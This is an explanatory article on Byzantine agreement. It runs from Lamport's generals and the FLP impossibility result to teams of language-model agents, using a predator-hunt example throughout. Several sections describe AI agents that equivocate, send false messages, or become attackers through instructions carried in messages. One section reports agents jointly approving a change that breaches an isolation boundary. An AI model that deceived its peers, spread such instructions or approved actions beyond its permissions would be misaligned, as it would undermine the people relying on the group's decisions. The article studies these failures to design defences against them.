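# Byzantine agreement and mis-coordination among AI agents

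## Agents, messages and attackers in a group decision

Byzantine agreement is a problem in distributed computing, the study of computers that work together by exchanging messages. A group has to settle on one action although some of its members may send false messages, and the honest members do not know who those are. A solution is a protocol (a set of rules for what to send and how to decide) that meets two conditions whatever the dishonest members do. The agreement condition requires all honest members to take the same action. The consistency condition requires that, if they all began with the same observation, they take the action it calls for. A group that breaks agreement ends in mis-coordination, where some members act while the others stay out. Computer engineers met the problem in the 1970s, in machines that had to keep working when a part failed. Researchers now apply the same model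 to teams of AI agents.

### The model

*IBGP* (Mao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tests its agents in settings that include a simulated world of predators and prey, where the prey may kill a predator that attacks alone. In a hunt like this, five predators, A to E, might face a prey that at least three of them must attack together.

Each predator starts with an *initial observation*, also called its input, which is 1 if the prey is within reach and 0 if not. The agents then communicate in *rounds*. In each round, every agent sends a *message* to every other agent, reads the messages it received, and decides what to send next. After the last round, each agent chooses its *action*, which is 1 for joining the attack and 0 for staying out. Agents can't see each other's observations, so they learn about each other only through messages.

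The five predators, A to E, are *benign agents*, meaning they follow the protocol. A sixth member of the pack, X, is an *attacker*, or Byzantine agent. In the model, X can send any message to anyone at any time, or send nothing. A to E know that the pack may contain an attacker, but not that it is X, and a protocol can succeed without ever identifying X.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the hunt |
|---|---|---|
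| n | number of benign agents | 5 |
| t | number of attackers | 1 |
| N = n + t | number of all agents | 6 |
| k | coordination threshold: the smallest number of agents that must act together for the action to succeed | 3 |

Agent i's initial observation is x_i and its action is a_i, both either 0 or 1. The threshold k is a recent addition. The classical problem has no threshold and requires all n benign agents to take the same action. In much of the older literature, n is the total number of agents and m is the number of faulty ones, so that n corresponds to N in the table.

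### From faulty clocks to generals

Pease, Shostak and Lamport first stated the problem precisely in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980). All three worked at SRI International, a research institute in California. According to Lamport's later note on the paper, the SRI group building a fault-tolerant computer called SIFT had formulated the problem before he arrived. Such a computer runs several processors in parallel so that the non-faulty ones can outvote one that fails. The vote is reliable only if the non-faulty processors all start from the same data.

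A faulty processor can keep sound clocks from synchronizing by reporting different times to different processors. Suppose three processors try to keep time together by averaging their clocks. One sound clock shows 10:00 and the other 10:02, while the faulty processor reports 9:58 to the first and 10:04 to the second. The first processor computes an average of 10:00 and the second computes 10:02. Each average matches the processor's own clock, so neither processor adjusts its clock and the two never draw closer.

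Pease and colleagues therefore required every sound processor to end up with the same list of every processor's value. The entry for each sound processor must be its true value. The entry for a faulty processor may be anything, provided that it is the same in every copy. Once the lists match, any rule for averaging or voting gives the same result at every sound processor.

Two years later, Lamport, Shostak and Pease retold the problem as a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). Divisions of the Byzantine army are camped around an enemy city, and their generals must agree on a plan, such as attack or retreat. They can communicate only by messenger, and some of them are traitors. The paper also splits the group decision into smaller steps in which one general, the commander, sends a value to the rest. The group repeats this with each general as commander until everyone holds the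 shared list. In a note on the paper, Lamport explains that he thought a well-known puzzle about dining philosophers had drawn more attention than it deserved because it was told as a story, and he wanted the same attention for a problem he considered important. He originally made the generals Albanian, but changed this after a colleague, Jack Goldberg, pointed out that Albanians might object.

### Stopping, lying and equivocating

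How much harm X can do depends on how it fails. Suppose A, B and C have the prey within reach (observation 1) while D and E do not (observation 0), and the pack uses a one-round rule in which an agent joins if at least four of the six reports, including its own, are 1. The threshold of four ensures that at least three of the reports of 1 are true even if X's is false. Every benign agent counts three honest reports of 1, so it joins only if X sends it a 1.

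Suppose X has stopped. Its silence counts as a 0, so everyone counts three and stays out. A failure partway through the round is harder to handle. If X reports a 1 to A and B and then fails, those two count four and the others count three. Another round can fix this, because A and B can pass on what they heard. If members only ever fail by stopping, the others have no reason to doubt them.

An agent that sends everyone the same lie can change the outcome without splitting the group. If X reports 1 to all five, they all count four and join. Lamport and colleagues did not consider this much of a threat to a majority vote, because a few traitors can tip the vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and then neither choice is clearly bad. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) limits the attackers in its experiments to this kind of fault. An attacker may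 propose any number and argue for it in any way, but every recipient gets the same message.

*Equivocation* is the fault that makes Byzantine agreement difficult. If X reports 1 to A and B but 0 to C, D and E, then A and B count four and join, while the others count three and stay out. Two predators then face prey that takes three to bring down, even though all five followed the rule. *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, 2012) describes equivocation as making conflicting statements to different processes. *Bridging Theory and Practice* (2026), a catalogue of security properties, adds that the messages must differ within one run of a protocol that calls for the same message to all. Some protocols prescribe different messages for different recipients, and sending those is not a fault.

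Equivocation can happen without malice. Lamport and colleagues describe a faulty input unit that puts a marginal signal on a wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1, so having every processor read the same wire doesn't ensure that they get the same value. Even a working clock can give two processors different times if they read it just as it advances.

### False messages and captured agents

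In all these cases X did its harm through messages alone. Such an attack is a *communicative attack*, and it does not require control of any agent's behaviour. In the learning experiments of Mao and colleagues, the adversary controls what the attackers communicate but not how they act. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) goes further and assumes that every agent follows the protocol. The adversary attacks the communication links instead, and may alter or drop up to a fixed number of messages per time step, including messages that one agent relays for another.

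A designer can promise more against this weaker adversary. Lee and Panagou study agents that learn jointly by trial and error. Earlier methods could bring such agents only near the result they would have reached without an attack. Lee and Panagou prove that the agents reach exactly that result if the attack is confined to the links, there are enough redundant paths, and what the agents learn has a simple linear form.

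An adversary that takes over an agent also controls its actions. A captured X can promise to attack and then stand still, or attack when the pack has decided to wait. The definitions therefore exclude attackers' actions. Only benign agents have to agree, and in the hunt three *benign* predators must attack, regardless of where X is.

The recipient of a false message cannot always tell which kind of attack is under way. If C gets a false report from X, the fault may be in X or in the line between them. Lamport and colleagues observe the same about unsigned messages, and conclude that broken lines and broken processors must both count toward the number of faults a protocol is built to tolerate.

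### Rounds, links and signatures

The 1982 paper assumes that each message arrives as sent, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can tell when a message is missing.

An agent needs a deadline to detect a missing message, so the model uses *synchronous* rounds, in which every message of a round arrives before the next round begins. Let μ be the longest time that producing and delivering a message can take, and τ the largest difference between two benign agents' clocks. If a sender should start producing a message at time T, the message must arrive by T + μ + τ on the receiver's clock. If it arrives later or never, the sender is faulty. For a language model, μ includes the time to write an answer, which varies a good deal, and a benign agent that exceeds the limit looks exactly like a faulty one. Berdoz and colleagues avoid this problem by running their agents in a simulator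 that delivers the messages round by round.

The standard model also assumes a *complete network*, with a direct link between every two agents. The hunt has 15 links and carries 30 messages a round. Because A can reach B directly, X cannot tamper with the messages between them. If X were the only route from A to B, no protocol could guarantee that A's report reached B. Real networks are often sparser, and in those the attackers' positions matter as well as their number.

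An agent may know who sent it a message without being able to prove this to others. Suppose X reports 1 to A and 0 to C, and A then tells C, "X reported 1 to me." C knows that this message came from A, but it cannot tell whether X equivocated or A is lying, and A cannot prove what X sent. A *signed message* would solve this problem. If X must sign its reports in a way that nobody else can imitate and anybody can check, A can forward the signed 1. C already holds a signed 0, and the two together prove that X equivocated. *uBFT* (2022), a paper on fast fault-tolerant replication, calls this property transferable authentication, which means that whoever has verified where a message came from can pass on the proof. Digital signatures have this property, but message authentication codes do not. These codes are tags computed with a key that only the sender and one receiver share, so the receiver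 could have made the tag itself.

Pease and colleagues described a version of signed messages in 1980, using what they called authenticators. A faulty processor could still misreport its own value or fail to relay what it had received, but it could not alter another processor's report undetected. This restriction lets a group withstand more attackers than it can with unsigned messages.

How strong the signature must be depends on whether faults are random or malicious. The 1982 paper describes a signature that takes very little computation, in which the sender multiplies the message by a secret odd number K and keeps the remainder after division by P, a power of two. A processor that malfunctions at random produces the right signature with probability 1/P. An intelligent adversary would do much better, because others check the signature with the inverse of K, from which K is easy to compute.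 Guarding against malicious agents therefore requires a proper cryptographic signature. Each decision also needs its own serial number, or X could replay a genuine "1" that A signed for yesterday's hunt. If an adversary captures an agent together with its key, signatures help only by making that agent's contradictions provable.

### Why the model applies to AI agents

Language-model agents are programs in which a language model reads incoming messages and decides what to write and do. Such agents now work in large teams. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by a team of a thousand agents, and *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI used ten thousand on one mathematical problem.

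According to Mao and colleagues, such an agent may write something that is false or that doesn't match what it then does, either because it hallucinates, that is, produces a confident falsehood, or because someone has compromised it. General-purpose agents also communicate largely in free text, with no built-in broadcast module to ensure that everyone gets the same message. An agent that answers two other agents separately can easily give them different answers, which is in effect equivocation, whatever the cause.

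*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses "Byzantine" for both *faulty* agents, which follow the protocol but make mistakes, and *adversarial* agents, which ignore it. The other agents cannot tell the two apart, although a faulty agent may correct itself in a later round. The classical 1982 definition is narrower. By that definition, a predator that misjudges the distance and faithfully reports its wrong estimate to everyone is a benign agent with a wrong input. The paper's agents answer questions that have a correct answer, so in this setting a sincere error does as much damage as a lie.

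*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) objects that the standard model assumes a fixed, known number of attackers, whereas a compromise can spread among language-model agents, since a message may carry instructions that turn its reader into another attacker. The survey concludes that the classical guarantees do not apply to such networks. That goes too far, because t is an upper limit, and a guarantee for t attackers holds as long as no more than t agents become attackers. Still, it is hard to say what value of t a designer should plan for. Besides agents compromised by others, t has to cover honest mistakes, because Mao and colleagues count any agent that misunderstands the protocol as an attacker. In a team made of copies of one model, a text that misleads one copy may well mislead the others too.

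## What the agreement condition requires

For the actions of the n benign agents, Mao and colleagues write the agreement condition as

a_1 = a_2 = … = a_n.

Each of the five benign predators in the hunt can either attack or stay out, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. Only two satisfy the agreement condition: all five attack, or all five stay out. When X equivocated and only A and B joined the attack, the pack violated the condition.

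### Who must agree, and on what

The formula leaves out X's action, since only benign agents have to agree. An agent that fails by stopping may still act before it stops. Suppose A decides to attack, charges and then collapses. The usual condition covers only agents that follow the protocol to the end, so the other four may still decide not to attack. *A Topological Characterization of Stabilizing Consensus* (Schmid, Felber and Rincon Galeana, 2024) also defines *uniform* agreement, under which any two agents that decide must decide alike, even if one of them fails later. A designer can require this only where agents fail by stopping or by losing messages, since no protocol controls what an attacker decides.

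The condition doesn't limit what agents say or believe before they act. They can change their proposals from round to round, and D can join the attack while still believing that the prey is out of reach. An agent doesn't have to know that the others agree with it. A weaker condition, *graded consensus*, provides some of that knowledge. *A Simple Phase-King Protocol with Predictions* (Giannoulea, Papadoulis et al., 2026) uses it as a building block. Each agent ends with a value and a grade of 0 or 1, and it may have grade 1 only if every other benign agent ends with the same value. If all of them have grade 0, their values may differ.

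The agreement condition also does not require the common action to be a good one. If all five predators charge when the prey is out of everyone's reach, they still agree. A pack that always stays out never eats, but it agrees in every hunt, whatever X sends. The consistency condition is meant to exclude such a pack.

Groups of language models often agree on a wrong answer. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three different models debate 4,158 multiple-choice questions over four rounds. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and 469 of those debates (23.9%) ended with all three giving the same wrong answer. The share was 34.8% in law and 12.1% in mathematics. A system that acts as soon as its agents agree would act on all of these errors.

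The models' stated probabilities helped detect errors that the votes alone did not reveal. Wang and colleagues averaged the probabilities and kept every answer above a threshold, which they had set using other questions with known answers. This left more than one answer in 81.9% of the cases where the models were unanimous and wrong, but also in 31.9% of the cases where they were unanimous and right.

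### Agreement without a decision

Schmid and colleagues' agreement condition requires that if two agents have decided, their decisions are equal. Only two different decisions can violate it, so it holds when no agent, or only one, has decided. A group that deliberates forever without deciding therefore satisfies it.

*Termination* is the separate requirement that every benign agent eventually decides. It is hard to combine with agreement because an agent that waits for more messages is less likely to contradict the others, but those messages may never come. Most failures in the language-model groups that Berdoz and colleagues tested were failures of termination. The groups ran out of time or stopped converging, and seldom settled on a corrupted value.

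In a hunt, a predator that has not yet decided stands still, just as if it had chosen 0. If A and B decide to attack and set off while C, D and E are still exchanging messages, no two decisions conflict, but the prey faces only two predators. Synchronous rounds prevent this because all the predators can decide after the same last round.

That solution needs a limit on how long messages take. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that without one, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one agent may stop. In a deterministic protocol, an agent's input and the messages it receives fully determine what it does next. The result holds even though no agent lies, every message eventually arrives intact, and only *some* agent has to decide. To exclude the group that always chooses 0, the theorem requires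 only that each of the two decisions be possible from some set of inputs. But the agents have no synchronized clocks and cannot tell a stopped agent from a slow one.

The proof assumes that a protocol guarantees a decision and derives a contradiction. A situation is *open* if the group could still end with either 0 or 1, depending on the order of events.

1. **Some starting situation is open.** Suppose instead that the inputs always fixed the outcome. Some inputs lead to 0 and others to 1, and one can get from the former to the latter by changing one agent's input at a time. At some point, then, a change in a single input, say E's, flips the outcome. But E may stop before it sends anything. The others then cannot tell the two cases apart, so they must decide the same in both.
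2. **Any waiting message can arrive, perhaps after some delay, and leave the situation open.** Suppose instead that the arrival of a certain message at E always settled the outcome. There would then be two situations, one step apart, in which its arrival settled the outcome as 0 and as 1 respectively. If another agent takes the step between them, that step and the arrival can happen in either order with the same result, so a situation already settled as 0 would lead to 1. If E itself takes the step, E might stop just before it, and the others would have to decide without E. But E may only be slow. When it resumes, either outcome is still possible, although the others have already decided.
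3. **The group can stay open forever.** Starting from an open situation, apply step 2 again and again, giving each agent its turn and delivering its oldest waiting message. Every message arrives, and nobody ever decides.

No agent actually stops in this endless run. The possibility that one might have stopped is enough to rule out a guarantee.

*Circumventing the FLP Impossibility Result with Open Atomic Ethernet* (2026) argues that the theorem is commonly misread as proof that distributed consensus is impossible, when it applies only to one particular model of a system. Fischer and colleagues said much the same. They suggested making more realistic assumptions about timing, or requiring termination only with probability 1, which protocols that use random choices can achieve. They also gave a protocol that works with unlimited delays if a majority of the agents are running at the start and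 none stops later.

The theorem is now used in arguments about teams of coding agents. *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem*, a post on kirancodes.me, points out that a language-model agent may read a message only after it finishes a chain of reasoning or a tool call, so nobody can say how long delivery will take. An agent that starts a script with an endless loop has in effect stopped. The post concludes that smarter language models will not remove the limit, which is correct for the 1985 formal model because it already allows each agent unlimited memory and any deterministic rule. But designers don't have to keep that model's assumptions, and the post itself names limiting message delay as the standard way out, which requires more messages.

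### When close is enough

Some tasks don't need identical values. In *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1986) let each agent start with any real number. The benign agents' final values must lie within a preset tolerance ε of each other and within the range of the benign agents' initial values. The paper's suggested uses are clock synchronization and smoothing sensor readings.

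Suppose the predators want to gather at one point along a river. A to E propose points 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 metres from a certain tree, while X proposes 0 metres to A and 100 metres to E. In Dolev and colleagues' method, each agent discards the t lowest and t highest values it receives and averages a selection of the rest. When t = 1, it averages all the remaining values.

| Agent | Values received, including its own | Values kept | New position |
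|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 | 10, 12, 14, 16 | 13 |
| E | 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 100 | 12, 14, 16, 18 | 15 |

The benign positions were 8 metres apart and are now at most 2 metres apart, whatever X told B, C and D. Another round brings them within half a metre, which is close enough for a meeting. In general, each round at least halves the spread if N is greater than 3t. A variant works even with no bound on message delay if N is greater than 5t.

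Approximate agreement is not enough when each predator in a pack must either attack or stay out. Suppose the predators average their 0s and 1s in the same way, and each attacks if its result is at least 0.5. A predator that ends at 0.49 stays out while another at 0.51 attacks. Further rounds narrow the gap but may leave the two on opposite sides of the threshold. No rounding rule can fix this in general, because such a rule would let agents with unbounded message delays reach exact agreement, which the 1985 theorem rules out.

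Averaging can also produce a value that nobody proposed. Charron-Bost and Moran (2019), in *MinMax Algorithms for Stabilizing Consensus*, note that averaging is therefore unsuitable when the result must be one of the inputs. If two predators want to pass a tree on the left and three want to pass it on the right, averaging their directions may lead them into the tree.

### Whether agreement must last

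In the model of Fischer and colleagues, an agent can write its decision only once. This suits an attack, since a predator can't take back a charge. Charron-Bost and Moran study a weaker requirement called *stabilizing consensus*, which lets agents keep changing their outputs as long as they all eventually settle on the same value for good. According to Schmid and colleagues, agents can achieve this even when delays are unbounded and one agent may stop, conditions under which a final decision can't be guaranteed. However, an agent may not know when the last change has happened. This is acceptable for copies of a database, because they can be corrected later.

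Language-model agents revise their answers as they read each other's reasoning, so a majority in one round may be gone in the next. In an example from *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), three agents answer 17, 17 and 13. After they exchange their reasoning, their answers become 13, 17 and 13. A system that stopped at the first majority would have returned the wrong answer, 17.

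Their definition drops the requirement of a single common value. The group may output several solutions over time, but each must be at least as good as the one before, according to a quality measure that is part of the definition but that no agent can access. Every output must also be at least as good as the best of the initial solutions from some majority of the agents, and some agent must eventually output a solution.

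In the protocol, called Aegean, an elected leader sends out the task, waits for solutions from a majority of agents, and sends those solutions to every agent. Each agent reads them and returns a revised solution. This cycle repeats until at least α agents give the same answer and that answer persists for β consecutive rounds. With α = β = 2, if the majority answer changes from 17 in round 1 to 13 in round 2, the count restarts. The leader returns 13 if it is still the majority answer in round 3. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) proposes a different stopping rule. After each round, a judge model scores how closely the agents' positions match, and a statistical test on the scores determines whether to continue.

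Waiting one extra round raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 85% at β = 1 to about 98% at β = 2, with three models and α = 2. Larger values of β added time without improving accuracy. Ruan and colleagues also compared Aegean with a system that runs a fixed number of rounds and waits for every agent in each. With commercial models, Aegean cut the average time from 49.2 to 8.0 seconds on the school problems and from 543.6 to 198.8 seconds on olympiad problems. Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 97% against 98% on the school problems and 47% against 49.5% on the olympiad problems.

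The guarantee that solutions never get worse depends on the strong assumption that an agent reading a set of solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. Ruan and colleagues tested this by having a weak model, Llama 3.1-8B, exchange solutions with a strong one, DeepSeek-R1. On competition problems, the weak model's accuracy rose from 3% to 54.4%, which they count as support for the assumption. But the strong model's initial solutions were right 70% of the time, so the weak model should have reached at least 70% if the assumption held.

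Other experiments give the assumption less support. In the debates that *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) analyses, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that when agents running the same small model disagreed at first, wrong peers swayed the correct agent in 35–40% of cases. Without the assumption, Aegean's stopping rule still shows that an answer has persisted, but not that it is at least as good as earlier ones.

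Persistence itself is easy to get. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran twelve-round debates among three copies of the same small model, for each of three models. By the last round, 94–99% of the groups that initially disagreed were unanimous, and few agents were still changing their answers. When the copies reconsidered the same questions without seeing each other's answers, only about 36% of such groups ended unanimous.

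Such agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the agents no longer make separate mistakes. Batra and colleagues measure this by calculating how many independent voters three agents are equivalent to. Their formula is 3 / (1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between one agent being right and another being right. The result is three if the agents' errors are unrelated and one if they are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds of debate, the three copies were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they worked alone.

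Aegean is built to return one good answer, but a hunt also needs the predators to agree on it. The leader can return 13 while the third agent still holds 17. This does no harm to a person who asked a mathematics question, but it would leave a predator out of the attack. The protocol also assumes that agents fail only by ceasing to respond. If X took part, its false vote could supply one of the α matching answers, and if the others elected X as leader, it could return any answer.

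## Why identical inputs must yield identical actions

The consistency condition covers the cases in which all benign agents begin with the same observation. For either value of x, it requires that

if x_1 = x_2 = … = x_n = x, then a_1 = a_2 = … = a_n = x.

If all five predators have the prey within reach, all five must attack. If none of them has, all five must stay out.

Mao and colleagues paraphrase the formula as a rule that agents with identical observations must take identical actions, which is weaker than the formula itself. Agreement already requires all benign agents to take the same action, whatever they observed, so under the paraphrase consistency would add nothing, and a pack that never attacks would satisfy both conditions. The formula excludes that pack because it also specifies which action the agents must take.

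Five observations can combine in 32 ways, and the condition applies to only two of them, all 1s and all 0s. In the 30 mixed cases the pack may attack or stay out, as long as all its members do the same.

### The argument for the condition

The case for consistency rests on four premises.

1. **Agreement and termination are not enough.** Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *On the Validity of Consensus*, point out that agents can satisfy both by always deciding the same predetermined value. They need no messages for this.
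2. **The action should depend on what the agents observe.** A pack with a constant rule behaves the same way whether or not there is any prey.
3. **Only benign agents' observations should count.** An attacker can claim to have observed anything.
4. **If all benign agents observe x, their observations support only action x.** Any other action would have to come from an attacker or from a fixed default.

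The first two premises would also justify much weaker conditions. Suppose a pack attacks only if all six members report 1. Its action depends on what the predators observe, but X can prevent every attack by reporting 0. Consistency rules out this veto, because five benign predators that all observe 1 must attack regardless of what X reports.

A designer might still want the veto, which lets any member call off the attack. It may be wise if a needless attack would kill people and a missed hunt would only mean losing one meal, since staying out is then a sensible default. The consistency condition treats the two actions alike, so it suits groups in which an adversary could do serious harm either by blocking the action or by provoking it.

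Lamport and colleagues began with the broader aim of preventing a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan. They considered a bad plan hard to define precisely, so they instead had the generals apply a robust method, such as a majority vote, to their shared list of values. Consistency follows if the loyal generals outnumber the traitors. When all the loyal generals report "attack", most entries on each of their lists are "attack", so the vote results in "attack".

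### Why an agent cannot act on its own observation

The simplest way to satisfy consistency is for each agent to act on what it observed. If all of them observed x, they all take action x, again without messages. But this rule violates agreement whenever the observations differ. A constant rule preserves agreement but violates consistency. Decentralized Thoughts (2022), a blog on distributed computing, notes that any two of agreement, termination and a condition of this kind are easy to achieve together, but all three are difficult.

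A predator that observes 1 doesn't know whether the others did too. Suppose A to D observe 1 and E observes 0, while X reports 1 to A and 0 to E. A counts five 1s and one 0. It can't rule out that E is the attacker and the other five are benign and unanimous, so it must attack to guarantee consistency. E counts four 1s and two 0s, including its own. Since there is at most one attacker, E knows that the benign observations are mixed, so consistency doesn't determine its action. But because A must attack, the pack breaks agreement if E stays out.

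Changing the threshold of the one-round rule from four reports of 1 to some other number λ doesn't solve this. Consistency limits λ to 2, 3, 4 or 5. With λ = 1, X could start an attack that no benign predator's observation supports, and with λ = 6 it could stop one that all five support. But for any λ from 2 to 5, if exactly λ − 1 benign predators observe 1, X can report 1 to A and 0 to everyone else, and A attacks alone. The agents therefore need further rounds to find out what the others heard.

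### Hard cases

If A to D can reach the prey but E cannot, the consistency condition does not apply, and the whole pack may stay out. Decentralized Thoughts considers this condition too weak for a vote, where a choice shared by all but one of the benign agents should win.

No protocol can guarantee that the group always follows the majority of its benign members, which would otherwise be an obvious remedy. Suppose X is the attacker, A, B and C report 1, and D, E and X report 0. Most benign members then favour attacking. The same six reports could come from a group in which C is the attacker and X is benign, in which case most benign members favour staying out.

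The blog describes a 2002 result by Fitzi and Garay that, in networks with no limit on message delay, a group can guarantee to follow the benign majority if it leads by at least 2t + 1, but not if it leads by only 2t. A lead of 2t is too small because t slow agents on the leading side and t attackers voting against it can cancel it. In the hunt, A to D lead E by three, which is exactly 2t + 1, so a pack could guarantee that it will attack. The guarantee may add nothing in smaller groups. If t of 3t + 1 agents are attackers, only 2t + 1 are benign, so a lead of 2t + 1 requires them to be unanimous.

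The consistency condition is thus a minimum, and a protocol may provide more. In this case, if the predators vote on identical lists of all six reports, at least four entries are 1, so the pack attacks regardless of what X reports.

Unanimous agents can also be wrong. Suppose fog makes the prey look closer than it is, and all five predators observe 1. They must then attack to satisfy consistency. Even if X reports 0, which happens to be right, the pack must override it, just as it would override a lie.

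*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes how AI agents might fail in this way. An operator proposes giving a read-only software account permission to change a live system. Several AI agents review the same request and evidence. They follow the voting protocol, sign their votes and each send everyone the same message, and enough of them approve. But the change breaches an isolation boundary the system was supposed to maintain. Agents may make the same mistake because they share a model, a prompt, a source of documents or a tool.

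He and Yu therefore add to the usual limit t on attackers a limit e on the number of protocol-following agents that may endorse the same invalid action. If approval takes q signatures, attackers and mistaken agents can together approve an invalid action once t + e reaches q. In a team of six with one attacker and q = 4, three agents that make the same mistake are enough. He and Yu propose estimating e from test cases, as a bound that holds with a stated probability. Adding agents helps only if it measurably makes shared errors less likely. He and Yu cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed together.

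The consistency condition is also weaker when there are more than two possible values. With two, the group always decides a value that some benign agent observed, because deciding 1 when every benign agent observed 0 would break the condition. Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues, in *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement*, give the example of sensors that must agree on a room's temperature. Small measurement errors make their readings differ, so the condition does not apply, and the group may adopt an attacker's reading. Georgiou, Piduguralla and Peri (2025), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Consensus in GPU-Inspired Shared Memory*, add that the group may even decide a value that nobody proposed. Language-model agents that propose plans in free text rarely choose exactly the same words, so the condition would hardly ever apply to them unless something first sorted the plans into a few options.

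### Would copies of one model act alike anyway?

Even a team of copies of one model needs the condition. Copies of a deterministic program do the same thing when they receive identical text, but agents in a group receive different messages, especially if an attacker equivocates. Language models also usually pick their words partly at random, and the order or wording of the options can affect their choice. Two studies from 2026 measured how well language models coordinate when they cannot communicate and no attacker is present.

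Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had copies of thirteen models play about 53,000 single-round games. Each copy knew that the other players ran the same model. The researchers rotated the labels of the options so that a habit of picking the first one would not be mistaken for coordination. They scored the results from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In one game, two copies that both choose A receive 3 and 2, while players who randomize independently at the equilibrium average 1.2 each.

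Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of seven types of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four. Copies did best when they had to match each other. When they had to choose different actions, several smaller models scored below −0.5 because identical reasoning led both copies to the same choice.

The advantage mostly disappeared in larger groups. Sinishaw and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models in games between two teams of two or three agents each, leaving out the two commercial models because of the cost. One game rewards the teams for dividing between the options in similar proportions. With two options, the best score was 0.13, and eight models scored below zero. Adding a third option lowered the score of Gemma 4 e4B, one of the two leading models, from 0.13 to −0.12. The models did better in a game that resembles the hunt, where each team needs a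 minimum number of agents to choose the right action. They scored 0.06 to 0.59 with two options and −0.02 to 0.24 with three.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, examined why such coordination fails. In one of their games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off at no cost, or pay 5 points to remove the wall. Removing the wall guarantees a total of 5. The light could earn 10, but only if both players read it the same way, and nothing in the game determines whether "on" means cat or dog. (Either player can also end the game for a point or less.)

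Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat, so it coordinated well with itself. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on" to mean dog, and each model described its own choice as natural. Pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed.

Hayler and colleagues then told the agents that they were playing with an identical copy, and coordination got worse. The objection implies that it should have improved, since a model with a settled idea of the natural convention could rely on its copy to share it. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to about 5%, and in the rest it switched on the light whichever animal it saw. This is a constant rule of the kind that consistency excludes, and Bob learns nothing from the signal because every copy of Alice sends the same one.

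The agents' behaviour also changed when the researchers replaced "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light, or translated the game into German, although the payoffs stayed the same. More capable models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, while two small open-weight models found the safe strategy in the original version.

Giving agents a shared rule helped more than giving them the same model. Hayler and colleagues instructed all agents to avoid any convention that an equivalent one could replace, and the agents consistently removed the wall. The instruction also reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2. In repeated games, it made agents so cautious that they kept taking the safe option when they could have established a convention.

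Neither study tests consistency directly, because the players in Hayler and colleagues' game have different roles and those in Sinishaw and colleagues' games have no private observations. But both are evidence against relying on similarity instead of a protocol.

### Alternatives to consistency

Suppose the predators must gather at a single point along the river. X proposes a point 40 metres from the tree. In one case all five benign predators propose 14 metres, and in another they propose 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18. Every predator can check that the bank is dry from 0 to 50 metres. The table lists the points each condition permits.

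| Condition | All five propose 14 | They propose 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | only 14 | any point |
| Weak validity | any point | any point |
| Benign proposal | only 14 | 10, 12, 14, 16 or 18 |
| External validity | any point from 0 to 50 | any point from 0 to 50 |
| Benign range | only 14 | any point from 10 to 18 |

**Weak validity** applies only when all N agents are benign and all propose x, in which case the group must decide x. It does not apply in either case, because X is an attacker. Once a benign agent detects any fault, the group may fall back on a default, so a single attacker can cancel every action. In return, the group can withstand more attackers. With signatures and synchronous rounds, weak validity is achievable for any t below N, according to Constantinescu and colleagues. *Make Every Word Count* (Cohen, Keidar and Spiegelman, 2022) points out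 that consistency requires N to be at least 2t + 1 even then.

Requiring **a decision that some benign agent proposed** rules out X's 40 metres even when the benign proposals differ. Georgiou and colleagues, among others, call this "strong" validity, a name that others use for consistency. This requirement becomes harder to guarantee as the number of possible values grows. If six predators propose six different points and one predator is an attacker, nobody can tell which point to exclude. Neiger proved in 1994 that, with m possible values and no signatures, N must exceed both 3t and mt even in synchronous rounds. A pack of six with one attacker can therefore choose safely among at most five points.

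The proof generalizes the example. Suppose there are N = mt agents, divided into m groups of t, and each group proposes a different value. If all the agents are benign, the protocol must still output a value, say the first group's. Now suppose the first group consists of attackers that behave exactly as before. The other agents cannot tell the difference, so they again decide on the first group's value, which no benign agent proposed. The agents can avoid this limit if the protocol may also output "no decision" when the benign inputs differ.

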